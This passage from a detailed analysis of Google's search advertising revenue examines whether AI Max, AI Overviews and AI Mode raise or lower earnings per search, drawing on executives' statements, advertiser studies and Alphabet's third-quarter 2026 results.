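In an ordinary search campaign, an advertiser decides how closely a search must match its keywords. With exact match, the ad can appear only on searches that mean the same as the keyword. Phrase match also allows longer searches that include that meaning, and broad match allows searches related to the keyword.

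AI Max loosens this system through three features listed on Google's marketing site, Think with Google: search-term matching, text customization and final URL expansion. Search-term matching determines which searches an ad may compete for. According to Google's help page, it applies broad match to the advertiser's keywords and uses "keywordless technology", which can find searches without relying on a keyword. Text customization changes the ad's wording, and final URL expansion changes the page that opens when someone clicks on the ad.

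Google's announcement of AI Max gives the example of a clothing shop whose only keyword is "red midi dress", set to exact match. The shop's ad would not appear for a search for "colorful midi dresses for spring and summer". With AI Max, the ad can enter the auction for that search. Google's software might then write a headline about spring dresses and send anyone who clicks to the shop's page of midi dresses instead of its home page.

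A shop that starts bidding on a search can raise Google's revenue in two ways. If no other shop was bidding, Google can sell an ad where it had sold none. If other shops were already bidding, the added competition can push up the price of a click.

Google has not always distinguished between searches that had earned it little or nothing and searches that are only new to a particular advertiser. In July, Schindler said AI Max was opening up "billions of net new searches that weren't really monetizable before", which suggests the first kind. In October 2025, however, he had described AI Max as matching advertisers to searches "they weren't reaching before", which could include searches their rivals had advertised on for years.

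Some of these searches may not be new to the advertiser. Daniliants' *What 23 tests reveal about Google AI Max performance* summarizes a nine-month study of 16 experienced advertisers. In the study, over half of the searches that looked new to a campaign were already reaching the same advertiser through another part of its account. In those cases, AI Max may only have moved spending from one campaign to another.

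"Billions" of extra searches with ads could also be a small increase for Google. Alphabet said in April 2025 that people made more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 1.25 trillion a quarter. If a fifth of them carried ads, there would be 250 billion searches with ads each quarter. Five billion more would add 2% to that number, and less than 2% to revenue if they earned less than average.

### What advertisers gain and what Google earns

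Schindler said in July that advertisers using AI-powered campaigns got on average 15% more conversions, or 15% more value from them, at a similar return on ad spend. A conversion is a purchase, a sign-up or another action the advertiser wants. The figure covers AI Max and Performance Max, an older campaign type in which Google's software places ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail and other Google properties.

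An increase in sales "at a similar return" implies that advertisers also spend more with Google. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on ads and makes $5,000 in sales from them, a return of five to one. If those sales rise 15% to $5,750 and the return stays the same, the shop must be spending $1,150, so Google earns $150 more.

In April, Schindler had instead claimed that these advertisers were getting more conversions "for the same spend". In that case the advertiser gains, but Google earns nothing extra until the advertiser raises its budget. One example from that call was Hilton's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which got a third more clicks "for a fifth of the spend". If that figure is literally true, Google earned much less from those ads than before.

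By April, more than 30% of customers' spending on Search went through AI Max or Performance Max. If the 15% gain applied to all that spending, and none of the extra money came from other Google campaigns, Search revenue would be about 4% higher than without these tools. Some of that gain would date from before the past year, because many advertisers already used Performance Max. Based on Google's figures, AI-powered campaigns therefore probably account for at most about four percentage points of the 17% growth. This rough estimate excludes Gemini's effect on ads outside these campaigns.

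Google did not say how it calculated the 15% figure. It could come from experiments that switched the tools on for some campaigns and off for similar ones, or from a comparison of advertisers who adopted the tools with those who did not. Such a comparison would be much weaker evidence, because companies that try new tools early may be better at advertising or growing faster anyway.

Schindler made an earlier version of the claim in July 2025, when he said that advertisers who turned on AI Max typically got 14% more conversions. Google's help page cites "Google internal data, 2025" for the figure and limits it to advertisers outside retail. PPC Land reported that Google gave no performance expectation for retail campaigns. The 14% figure therefore does not cover the sector that contributed the most to Search growth in the second quarter of 2026. Schindler did not say how far the newer 15%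 figure covered retailers.

The number of advertisers using AI Max, half a million, is also weak evidence of higher revenue, because a business can turn the setting on for just one small campaign. Schindler called AI Max the "core building block" for taking full part in Google's new AI experiences, which gives advertisers a reason to adopt it even if they doubt it will improve their results.

### Advertisers' objections

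Some advertisers found that conversions cost much more through AI Max than through other match types. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads AI Max Underperforming Other Match Types* reports a four-month test by the advertiser Xavier Mantica, in which each conversion cost $100.37 through AI Max, $52.69 through exact match and $43.97 through phrase match.

Smarter Ecommerce, which manages advertising for online shops, looked at 250 campaigns. The median campaign got 13% more conversion value with AI Max, close to Google's figure, Search Engine Journal reported. But the median cost per conversion rose 16%, which is hard to reconcile with "a similar return". The company also found, according to PPC Land, that orders through AI Max were worth substantially less than orders from other match types.

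Ginny Marvin, who answers advertisers' questions for Google, replied that extra sales usually follow the law of diminishing returns. An advertiser's best keywords already reach the people most likely to buy, so additional customers cost more to find. That reasonably explains a higher average cost, but the average can be much lower than the cost of each extra sale. For example, a shop that makes 100 sales at $50 each in advertising might make 113 sales at $58 each with AI Max. Its total advertising cost would rise from $5,000 to $6,554, so each of the 13 extra sales would cost about $120. Those sales would add to the shop's profit only if it earned more than $120 on each before advertising costs.

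Comparing match types within a campaign can also make AI Max look less effective than it is. Someone who searches for a product by name may be ready to buy, and exact match gets the credit for that sale. In Mantica's test, searches that only loosely matched a phrase keyword cost $97.67 per conversion, almost as much as AI Max. The high cost may therefore have come mostly from the looser matches, whichever setting found them. A better test would run the same campaign with and without AI Max and compare total sales and spending.

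Advertisers also complained that they could not see why their ads appeared. In one analysis that PPC Land cited, fewer than half of the search terms under AI Max showed a match to a keyword. This makes it harder for advertisers to tell which searches are worth paying for.

Google's favorable evidence is mostly case studies. According to Think with Google, additional conversions at ClickUp, a software company, rose 20%, and the cost of each fell 22%. In July Schindler cited AAA Auto Club Enterprises, which used AI Max to reach people making detailed insurance searches and got 17% more conversions at an 11% lower cost per lead. These results may well be accurate, but Google chose which customers to present. Mantica's test and the Smarter Ecommerce analysis that PPC Land described date from 2025, before AI Max left its test phase. Schindler said in April 2026 that the finished version had better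 targeting and ad text.

The objections weaken Google's sales pitch more than they reduce its revenue. In the example above, the shop spends 31% more on Google to make 13% more sales, so Google gains even if the shop regrets the spending. Google could lose revenue later if advertisers work out what the extra sales cost and cut their budgets. The published figures do not show whether that happened in the second quarter.

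### Ads in AI Mode

A conversational answer has no obvious place for the usual block of ads, so Google has been trying several formats. In October 2025, Schindler said Google would keep testing ads in AI Mode before expanding them. The table lists formats that Google described on its calls in 2026.

| Format | What the user sees | First described on a call |
|---|---|---|
| Ads below the response | Ads under the AI-written answer | February |
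| Direct Offers | A special offer from a seller, shown to someone who seems ready to buy | February |
| Retailer ads | Shops that sell a product the answer has recommended | April |
| Text ads with extra links | Links to parts of the advertiser's site that suit the conversation | July |
| Highlighted Answers | Labeled sponsored links inside a list in the answer | July |

Direct Offers had the most named partners. Gap, L'Oréal and Chewy had signed up to test it by April, and Schindler said in July that IHG Hotels & Resorts would soon show offers to people planning trips. Google introduced a newer format, Highlighted Answers, at its marketing event on 20 May, along with Conversational Discovery ads, PPC Land reported. Schindler said in July that Highlighted Answers was "showing early user traction", a claim about users rather than revenue.

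Google was also building ways to let people buy goods within its AI products. Its Universal Commerce Protocol is a technical standard that lets AI software communicate with shops' systems, and some shoppers can already use it to pay without leaving AI Mode. When an analyst asked in April how this would affect the number and price of ads, Schindler gave no forecast but said that carefully designed shopping pages would leave room for "interesting advertising models".

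These tests are at an early stage, so any revenue gains may take time to appear. Pichai said in July 2025 that Google would first build products people wanted to use and add commercial features over time. If so, AI Mode would attract many searches before it had many ads, and revenue would catch up later. In the meantime, revenue per search could fall, particularly if people used AI Mode for questions they would once have typed into ordinary search.

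The Gemini app, Google's separate AI assistant, had 950 million monthly users in July. Google earned money from it through subscriptions and had not announced plans for ads there. In February, Pichai said the company had seen no evidence that the app was taking searches away from Google Search. Schindler said in April that ad formats that worked in AI Mode should also work in the app.

### From "approximately the same rate" to "encouraged"

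Up to July 2026, Google disclosed no revenue figures for AI Max, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Investors had to judge what AI answers earned from executives' descriptions, which changed over time. The quotations below come from Alphabet's transcripts, except those from July 2026, which come from AllMind's.

| Call | On AI Overviews | On AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "we continue to see monetization at approximately the same rate" | Left out of the statement; still an experiment |
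| July 2025 | "We see monetization at approximately the same rate" | Left out of the statement |
| October 2025 | "we see the monetization at approximately the same rate" | "too early to tell" |
| February 2026 | "very excited about where we are" with ads | "early stages of experimenting with AI Mode monetization" |
| April 2026 | "driving overall Search growth", with no statement about earnings per search | Direct Offers are "resonating with users" |
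| July 2026 | "encouraged with monetization performance on queries that show AI Overviews" | Left out of that statement |

The 2025 version supported the argument that Google's revenue would rise if a search with an AI Overview earned about as much as one without, and AI Overviews led people to search more. AdExchanger, a trade publication, called the phrase "mantra-like" in July 2025.

Google never made the meaning of "the same rate" very clear. On the April 2025 call, Anmuth asked what it meant for how often people clicked on ads and then bought something. Schindler replied, "I don't think this is the moment to go into the details", Search Engine Land reported. According to AdExchanger, he would only repeat that the rate was about the same as in traditional search.

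The rate could stay the same even if people clicked on fewer ads, because 40 clicks at $1.50 and 30 clicks at $2 both bring in $60. The meaning of the rate also depends on which searches Google compared. Comparing car insurance searches that had an AI Overview with those that didn't would be a fair test. A comparison with the average search would show much less, because most searches carry no ads. Schindler said in October 2025 that the rate included ads above, below and within the AI response, so the claim covered the whole results page and did not show that ads inside the answers earned well.

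"Encouraged" is weaker because it could describe a rate slightly above, equal to or somewhat below the old one. Schindler said this was the case "even as we've expanded AI Overviews to more commercial queries", where Google has more ad revenue to lose if people stop clicking. A company that can still make a specific favorable claim has good reason to repeat it, so the change is a weak sign that the rate had slipped. However, the wording changed too early to match the slowdown. The old phrase was already gone in February 2026, when Alphabet reported 17% growth in Search, and growth then rose to 19%.

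More importantly, these statements don't cover AI Mode. Suppose Google earns six cents from an ordinary search, with or without an AI Overview, and two cents from an AI Mode search. If AI Mode's share of searches rises from 10% to 20%, average revenue per search falls from 5.6 to 5.2 cents, even though searches with AI Overviews earn as much as before. Google could then truthfully say that AI Overviews were doing well even as its revenue per search fell.

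In July 2026, Schindler described Search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, as "one connected experience" and called its overall performance "robust", but did not say how much Google earned from AI Mode searches.

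## The case that AI answers earn less per search

Google's critics accept that people are searching more, but argue that revenue grows more slowly than search use because a search answered by AI brings in less money than an ordinary one. In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, Forrester (2026) argued in November that AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue. Google had already said that lower monetization of AI Mode was one reason for slower growth, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026).

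In July, Google had said nothing of the kind. The argument rested on how search ads work and on what outsiders could measure.

### The four numbers behind search revenue

Search revenue is the product of four numbers:

**Revenue = searches × ads shown per search × clicks per ad × cost per click**

Ads shown per search is an average that includes the many searches with no ads, so it can be below one. Suppose Google shows 800 ads across 1,000 searches, users click on 5% of the ads, and advertisers pay $1.50 per click. Google earns 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.05 × $1.50 = $60. If any one of the four numbers falls by 10%, revenue falls by 10% unless another rises.

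An AI answer can reduce the number of ads per search by taking up space where ads would have appeared. It can also reduce clicks per ad. Before AI answers, someone choosing between two vacuum cleaners might have clicked on three shops' ads to read about the models. If the AI answer compares them, that person may click only once, when ready to buy.

Google could still earn as much from that shopper. If a shop used to pay for three clicks at $1.50 each to make one sale, it could afford $4.50 for a single click that reliably leads to a sale. Fewer ad spaces can also raise prices, because advertisers must compete harder for each one.

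Better matching, by contrast, raises both ads per search and clicks per ad. Google would earn more in total, though the average cost per click could fall because few advertisers may be competing for the newly matched searches.

### How AI Overviews and AI Mode differ

An AI Overview appears on the ordinary results page, so most of the usual ad space remains. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how Google can place ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the overview. Google takes these ads from advertisers' existing campaigns and ranks them in its existing auction.

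AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation. Froggatt (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode ads*, an analysis for the advertising-data company Adthena, that Google checks whether an ad suits the question, any follow-up questions and the AI answer. Ads are eligible only if they come from Shopping campaigns, Performance Max campaigns, or search campaigns that use broad match or AI Max. Advertisers that use only exact or phrase match cannot enter the auction, which may leave fewer bidders and lower prices.

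Ad revenue from AI Mode also depended on where the user was. Froggatt wrote that in August 2026 people in Britain could use AI Mode every day without seeing an ad, because Google was still showing the ads only in the United States, although it had also named India for the rollout. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google announced a wider international expansion in late October. During the second quarter, Google therefore earned no ad revenue when a British user searched in AI Mode instead of ordinary search.

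The two features also handle different kinds of searches. Google decides when to show an AI Overview, and it shows one much more often when a search is phrased as a question. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an academic study of 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, found overviews on 65% of searches phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the rest.

AI Overviews appear far less often when people are shopping than when they are looking for information. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found overviews on 36% of searches for information, 8% of searches comparing products and 5% of searches by people apparently ready to act or buy. Most AI Overviews therefore appear where Google had relatively little ad revenue to lose. However, users choose to open AI Mode and can use it for any search, including one for a mortgage or a new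 car.

### Added and substituted searches

This example uses invented numbers. An ordinary search earns 1.00 and an AI Mode search earns 0.40 in both years. In year one, people make 95 ordinary searches and 5 AI Mode searches. In year two, they make 120 searches in total, but the split can vary.

| | Ordinary searches | AI Mode searches | Total searches | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 95 | 5 | 100 | 97 |
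| Year two, if every new AI Mode search is extra | 95 | 25 | 120 (+20%) | 105 (+8%) |
| Year two, if ten ordinary searches also move to AI Mode | 85 | 35 | 120 (+20%) | 99 (+2%) |

Searches rise 20% in both versions of year two, but revenue rises only 8% in one and 2% in the other. Each extra AI Mode search adds 0.40 to revenue, and each ordinary search that moves to AI Mode reduces it by 0.60. If fourteen ordinary searches moved instead of ten, revenue would be lower than in year one.

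The dispute therefore depends on whether AI Mode searches add to ordinary searches or replace them. Google has said that people are searching more, but this does not show which is happening. If Google counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a search, it is even harder to tell.

Competition from AI assistants also complicates the comparison. Some people who use AI Mode might otherwise have asked ChatGPT, and Google would have earned nothing from those searches. For them, 0.40 is a gain, even if the same people used ordinary Google Search a year earlier.

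The example also shows how large a shift would explain the slowdown in the second quarter of 2026. Substitution slows year-over-year growth only if the loss it causes grows from one quarter to the next. At a loss of 0.60 per search, it would explain the whole 2.4-point slowdown if about another 4% of the previous year's searches had moved to AI Mode between the first quarter and the second. That would be a big change in three months, but a smaller one would be enough if exchange rates caused most of the slowdown, as Alphabet's currency figures suggest.

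### How often ads appear with AI Overviews

Ads appeared beside AI Overviews much more often late in 2025 than early in the year. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, tracked more than 10 million keywords and found ads on 5.17% of searches with an AI Overview in March 2025, as Mordi reported for the website Aigazine. The share stayed between about 4% and 7% until August, then reached 25.56% in October.

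Semrush's later study, Yudina and Skopec (2026), in *AI Overviews are expanding across commercial intent search [Study]*, covered more than 600,000 US desktop keywords from November 2025 to April 2026. Ads and overviews appeared together less often in early 2026 than during the holiday season, but about twice as often as a year earlier.

This increase may have come from ads added to searches that had an overview but no ads, which would add revenue, or from overviews added to searches that already had ads, which would put existing revenue at risk. Yudina and Skopec found signs of the latter. The share of product-research searches with an overview grew 71% in six months, and in finance, that share more than tripled. It fell 5% on searches by people ready to buy.

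Finance keywords with an overview cost advertisers an average of $4.84 per click, compared with $2.14 for those without. In jobs and education, the figures were $5.02 and $1.51. But keywords with an overview were cheaper in six of the ten industries. None of these comparisons shows that overviews change prices, because a search for the best credit card would attract high bids with or without an overview.

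### Do AI Overviews reduce clicks on ads?

To isolate the effect of an AI overview, researchers need to compare the same kinds of searches with and without it. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that did this with 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on desktop computers. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

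The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people and removed every AI Overview for another 374, moving the other results up. More than 95% of the people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The extension also recorded when an overview would have appeared, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same type of search in each group.

| Ad clicks per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
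|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an AI Overview | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Searches that do not | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Hiding the overviews with the extension made no measurable difference to ad clicks, but it sharply increased clicks on unpaid links, so it did change how people used the page.

In the table, searches that trigger an overview produced less than half as many ad clicks as other searches even when the overview was hidden. The overview therefore cannot be the cause of the gap, and a simple comparison of the two groups is misleading. People looking for information are probably less interested in ads, and Google may show them fewer.

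The result supports Google's 2025 claim that searches with AI Overviews earned at "approximately the same rate", at least in the number of ad clicks. The experiment did not measure what advertisers paid for those clicks.

The study was also too small to rule out a modest loss. About 29,400 searches triggered an overview, so at about 0.02 ad clicks per search, the result is based on only about 600 ad clicks. The published difference is zero to two decimal places, but the unrounded difference could be as large as 0.005, a quarter of that rate. Agarwal and Sen warn that their estimate for ads is imprecise and that detecting a smaller effect might take more data.

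A June 2026 revision of the paper still found no change in ad clicks, PPC Land reported. In that version, 71% of searches were for information and only 12% came from people ready to act or buy, so the experiment provides limited evidence about the searches advertisers value most. It also excluded phones, where an overview can fill most of the screen.

The experiment roughly tests Google's claim that AI Overviews lead people to search more. Participants who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and those who did not made about 5 fewer, with a margin of error of about 17. Google had said that overviews increased searches by over 10% among the types of search that show them, which would mean roughly four extra searches for each of these participants. The result is consistent with Google's claim, but also with no effect. Two weeks may be too short for people to change their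 habits.

### What advertisers' own data show

Marketing agencies can see many more ad clicks than researchers running an experiment can, but they cannot randomly choose which searches get an AI Overview. In Seer Interactive's November 2025 study, the share of ads that users clicked on informational searches with an AI Overview fell from 19.7% in June 2024 to 6.34% in September 2025, according to PPC Land. The study covered 3,119 searches, 42 organizations and 1.1 million ad appearances.

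The agency's much larger update in April 2026 did not show the same decline. It covered 53 brands and 296.9 million ad appearances.

| Share of ads clicked | January 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an AI Overview | 14.6% | 15.5% | 16.2% |
| Searches without one | 26.0% | 19.1% | 21.9% |

In the update, the September 2025 click rate for searches with an overview is more than twice as high as in the earlier study. The update includes shopping searches as well as informational ones, which may explain part of the difference. But its 2025 average for informational searches was also well above 6.34%, at about 11% for brands the overview did not link to and 16% for brands it did. The 68% fall reported in November 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what happened to Google's ads in general.

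In February 2026, the click rate was still about a quarter lower on searches with an overview than on searches without one. Seer Interactive says it cannot claim that overviews caused the gap, and the experiment shows how much the two kinds of search can differ even when nobody sees an overview.

Another problem is that the agency checked only once, near the end of the period, whether each search had an overview, and then applied that label to every month. Some searches labeled "with an AI Overview" probably had none in January 2025. The click rate for this group rose over the period, even though more of its searches were probably gaining overviews. This suggests that overviews did not greatly reduce ad clicks, although other changes to the ads could have hidden a loss.

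The agency also included only searches with complete ad data for every month of 2025, which would have excluded any search on which Google stopped showing ads. The study therefore provides some evidence about clicks per ad, but not about whether AI Overviews reduced the number of ads per search.

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that people clicked on unpaid results about half as often when an AI summary appeared. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Pew's finding doesn't cover ads, but Google's objection to unrepresentative searches applies equally to data from an agency's clients.

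Other data suggest that ads were getting a larger share of clicks. The search consultant Aleyda Solis compared clicks in January 2025 and January 2026 for several groups of US searches, including jeans, online games and greeting cards, using data from the web-analytics company Similarweb. The share of clicks changed most for text ads and, in the shopping categories, product ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) described the change for online shopping as a massive increase in ad clicks.

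However, ads can get a larger share of clicks without getting more clicks. If unpaid clicks fall from 60 to 40 while ad clicks stay at 20, the ads' share rises from 25% to 33%, but Google earns nothing extra. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of other changes Google made to the page during the year.

### How many ads AI Mode carries

The evidence that AI searches earn less is stronger for AI Mode, because so few of its answers carry ads. Adthena found ads on 5.8% of about 850,000 US searches it tracked in AI Mode in the second quarter of 2026, according to Froggatt. Anmuth said on Alphabet's April call that about 20% of Google searches had historically carried ads. Adthena's searches are not a random sample of what people ask, so the two percentages give only a rough idea of the gap.

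SE Ranking, another search-software company, found a much higher share because it looked only at commercial searches. It tested 50,032 US keywords across 20 business areas on 30 June 2026 and found text ads on 29.45% of them, according to TechWyse's *Google AI Mode Serves Text Ads on 29% of Commercial Queries*. SE Ranking said the true rate might be higher because AI Mode's results vary between sessions, Search Engine Land reported.

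Even so, about 70% of these searches showed no text ad in AI Mode, although SE Ranking had picked keywords that tend to trigger text ads. If most of those searches carry ads on the ordinary results page, Google loses many chances to earn money when people run them in AI Mode instead.

The loss in revenue may be smaller than the loss in ads. SE Ranking found that ads were much more likely to appear on searches with a high cost per click, so many of the missing ads may be cheap ones. When AI Mode showed text ads, it showed two of them 71% of the time, which gives the user a choice of advertisers.

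But some valuable kinds of search advertising were almost absent from AI Mode. Adthena found no AI Mode ads in its legal and banking categories, and healthcare accounted for only 0.38% of the ads it collected. Ads also rarely appeared when people searched for a brand by name. On the ordinary results page, companies often pay to appear above rivals in searches for their own names, so Google could lose that income when such searches move to AI Mode.

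Google responds that AI Mode is a young product and that ads will follow as it develops. The ads Adthena collected give some support to Google's claims about better matching. In two weeks of August, Adthena recorded 35,892 ads in AI Mode and never saw an advertiser use the same complete headline for two different questions. Google's software assembled new headlines from phrases the advertisers supplied. For example, one company's ad for travel credit cards ended differently depending on whether the user mentioned travel or everyday spending. Tailoring ads this way could increase clicks per ad, but Adthena had no data on clicks.

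Agarwal and Sen also sent 295 people to AI Mode for every search, but did not report how often these participants clicked on ads. Many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension, and those who stayed rated their searches more than a point lower on a five-point scale than people using ordinary Google did. This suggests that people would not readily switch to AI Mode for many of their ordinary searches, which would limit the revenue Google loses from substitution. But people who choose AI Mode for a suitable question may like it much better than people who had to use it for everything.

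Advertisers cannot fill this gap with their own records because Google's reports to them combine AI Mode clicks with other search clicks. Only Google can tell how often people click on an AI Mode ad and what those clicks cost.

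## What the third-quarter results showed

Alphabet reported its third-quarter results (July to September) on 28 October 2026. Search and other revenue grew 12% from a year earlier, down from 17% in the second quarter. Schindler told investors part of what outsiders had been unable to measure. He said that AI Mode searches were earning less than ordinary ones, and that their rapid growth was one reason for the slowdown.

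### Almost no growth since the second quarter

Google's "Search and other" revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter, up from $56.57 billion a year earlier, according to *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026). Revenue was only 0.1% higher than in the second quarter, whereas it rose 4.4% between the same two quarters in 2025 and about 2% in 2024. Because the third quarter is a day longer, revenue per day fell by about 1%.

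The third-quarter growth rates below come from Huamani, Ehsan's figures and Abu-Fadel's (2026) *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*.

| Year-over-year growth | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search and other | 17% | 12% |
| YouTube ads | 13% | 9% |
| Google Network (ads on partner sites) | −1% | 1% |
| **All Google advertising** | **14%** | **11%** |
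| Google Cloud | 82% | 103% |
| **Alphabet as a whole** | **24%** | **25%** |

Growth in YouTube ads slowed by about four percentage points, almost as much as growth in Search. AI Mode is unlikely to have caused the YouTube slowdown, so some of the slowdown in Search probably came from things that affected both businesses, such as exchange rates and the end of the World Cup. The comparison is imperfect because the tournament had helped YouTube more.

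According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest year-over-year rate in five years and credited Google's AI investments. He gave no figure. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), however, reported that growth in paid clicks fell from 13% to 8%.

### Schindler's four reasons

In July no analyst had asked why Search growth was slowing. In October one asked why faster growth in searches was not producing faster growth in revenue. Schindler gave four reasons, which Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, lists in this order:

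1. Exchange rates had turned against Google.
2. Some retailers in Asia-Pacific had cut their advertising after the European Union ended its "de minimis" exemption, which had favored low-value imports. Retailers that ship cheap goods to European shoppers had less reason to advertise to them once importing cost more.
3. Media and entertainment companies had returned to normal spending after the World Cup.
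4. AI Mode searches had grown strongly and earned less than ordinary searches.

Schindler called exchange rates "the single largest driver of Search deceleration relative to Q2", according to Ehsan. He did not rank the other three factors, so AI Mode was not necessarily the least important, though he listed it last. On AI Mode, he said the growth in searches had an effect "because of the lower monetization we were seeing". TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) pointed out that he did not say how much less an AI Mode search earned.

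The admission covered only AI Mode, so it does not contradict Google's earlier claim that searches with AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as other searches.

The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), attributed the slowdown to AI Mode's lower monetization and left out the other reasons. Southern's *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (2026) was more accurate.

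### Did AI Mode reduce revenue, or only revenue per search?

Schindler also said that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made those searches on Google. He added that many were "upper funnel" searches, which people make before they are close to buying anything. Ehsan noted that fewer of these searches end in a purchase, and that advertisers may bid less on them unless they see evidence that the ads are worth the cost.

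AI Mode could have reduced ad revenue only if some of its searches replaced ordinary ones, because extra searches cannot reduce revenue, however little they earn.

AI Mode could reduce revenue even if a "majority" of its searches are extra. Suppose an AI Mode search earns 40% as much as the ordinary search it might replace, and 55 out of 100 AI Mode searches are extra. Those 55 add 22 units of revenue (55 × 0.40). The other 45 replace ordinary searches and lose 27 units (45 × 0.60), leaving Google five units worse off. At this rate, AI Mode reduces revenue once more than 40% of its searches are replacements. If it earned only 20% as much, the threshold would be 20%.

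Schindler named AI Mode among the causes of slower revenue growth, which fits the stronger interpretation of his answer better than the weaker one. In the weaker interpretation, many extra searches with few ads widened the gap between searches and revenue, which the analyst had asked about, without reducing revenue.

### The harder comparison

Ashkenazi had warned in July that third-quarter growth would face a harder comparison, and the two-year calculation shows how much that affected the growth rate. Using rounded rates of 15% for the third quarter of 2025 and 12% for the third quarter of 2026, the result is 1.15 × 1.12, or about 1.29, down from 1.31 in the first two quarters of 2026. The Register's more exact 2025 figure, 14.5%, gives a slightly lower result.

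| Search and other | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $54.19 billion | $56.57 billion |
| Revenue in 2026 | $63.27 billion | $63.35 billion |
| Growth in 2025 | 11.7% | 14.5% |
| Growth in 2026 | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| **Growth over two years** | **30.4%** | **about 28%** |

If two-year growth had stayed at 30.4%, Search would have grown about 13.9% in the third quarter. By this measure, the harder comparison explains about 2.9 points of the 4.8-point slowdown, leaving 1.9 points, or about $1.1 billion of revenue, unexplained. According to Ehsan, Ashkenazi mentioned "about 3 points of growth" when discussing the comparison on the call, which is close to the 2.9 points calculated here. Leap years do not distort this calculation, as they did the first-quarter one.

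Sparks had named a fall below 31% as the warning sign in July, and growth was now clearly below it.

Analysts had already allowed for the harder comparison. They expected Search revenue of $64.85 billion, which would have meant growth of 14.6% over one year and about 31% over two. Actual revenue was $1.5 billion lower, which put one-year growth 2.7 points below their forecast. The comparison helps explain why growth fell, but not why it fell further than analysts expected. They may have been too optimistic, or one of Schindler's four reasons may have mattered more than they foresaw.

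### How much exchange rates could explain

Exchange rates explain much less of this slowdown than of the one in the second quarter. Forrester found in the earnings release that Alphabet's total revenue grew 25% in the third quarter, both as reported and in constant currency. Ashkenazi described exchange rates as a slight drag. Reported growth was 24.7% before rounding, and constant-currency growth must have been below 25.5% to round to 25%, so exchange rates reduced growth by at most about 0.8 points.

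The table makes the same assumption as the earlier estimate, that exchange rates affected Search as much as they affected Alphabet as a whole.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search growth as reported | 16.8% | 12.0% | −4.8 points |
| Effect of exchange rates, Alphabet as a whole | +0.8 points | 0 to −0.8 points | −0.8 to −1.6 points |
| **Estimated Search growth without exchange rates** | **16.0%** | **12% to 13%** | **−3 to −4 points** |

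Forrester reached a similar estimate of one to two points. The effect on Search could be larger, because Ashkenazi said in July that the loss would fall mainly on Search and YouTube ads. But even if the whole effect had fallen on those two businesses in both quarters, exchange rates would explain only about 2.5 points, roughly half the slowdown.

Exchange rates also reduced growth from the second quarter. Alphabet's total revenue rose 6% as reported and 7% in constant currency. If exchange rates reduced Search growth by the same one point, Search revenue would have risen about 1% in constant currency instead of staying flat.

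### How large the AI Mode effect could be

Schindler's ranking sets a rough upper limit on how much AI Mode slowed growth. If exchange rates were the largest cause and reduced growth by at most 1.6 percentage points, AI Mode reduced it by less than that, or less than about $0.9 billion in the quarter. With the higher estimate for exchange rates, the limit is about $1.4 billion.

If the harder comparison did slow growth by 2.9 points, the effect was probably smaller than either limit. Exchange rates and the comparison would together account for 3.7 to 4.5 of the 4.8 points, leaving 0.3 to 1.1 points, or about $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion, for AI Mode, the World Cup and the Asian retailers combined. Double counting is less likely here than in the second quarter, because exchange rates had added about one point to Alphabet's growth in both year-earlier quarters.

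The estimate for the comparison with last year is the weaker part of this sum. At about three points, it would be larger than the effect of exchange rates, so Schindler can't have been counting it when he called exchange rates the largest driver. It also assumes that a company that grew faster last year should grow more slowly this year. Without that assumption, three or four points are left unexplained, and AI Mode could account for a large part of them.

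### Temporary and lasting causes

Forrester argued that every cause Google gave would fade except AI Mode. Exchange rates stop affecting growth once they stop moving, advertisers adjust to new trade rules, and the World Cup was over. But Google was actively promoting AI Mode, so the drag on revenue would increase with use until its ads earned more. Forrester runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and disclosed that interest.

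AI Mode slows growth only while the revenue lost to it keeps increasing. If its share of searches stopped rising, revenue would remain lower than it might otherwise have been, but the growth rate would recover after a year. The World Cup will make growth look weaker again in the second quarter of 2027, when Alphabet compares its revenue with that of the tournament quarter.

Forrester also wrote that, after two years of argument based on outside estimates, the effect of AI answers had now appeared in Google's own revenue. But Alphabet did not publish AI Mode's share of that revenue, so the new evidence is Schindler's statement about the direction of the effect. The statement is credible because it was bad news for Google and he had little reason to invent it, though blaming a young product that should improve is more comfortable than blaming weak demand.

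Ehsan was more optimistic, partly because the largest drag on growth had been exchange rates, not the product. But that is little help in predicting how long the smaller drags will last.

### More ads in AI Mode

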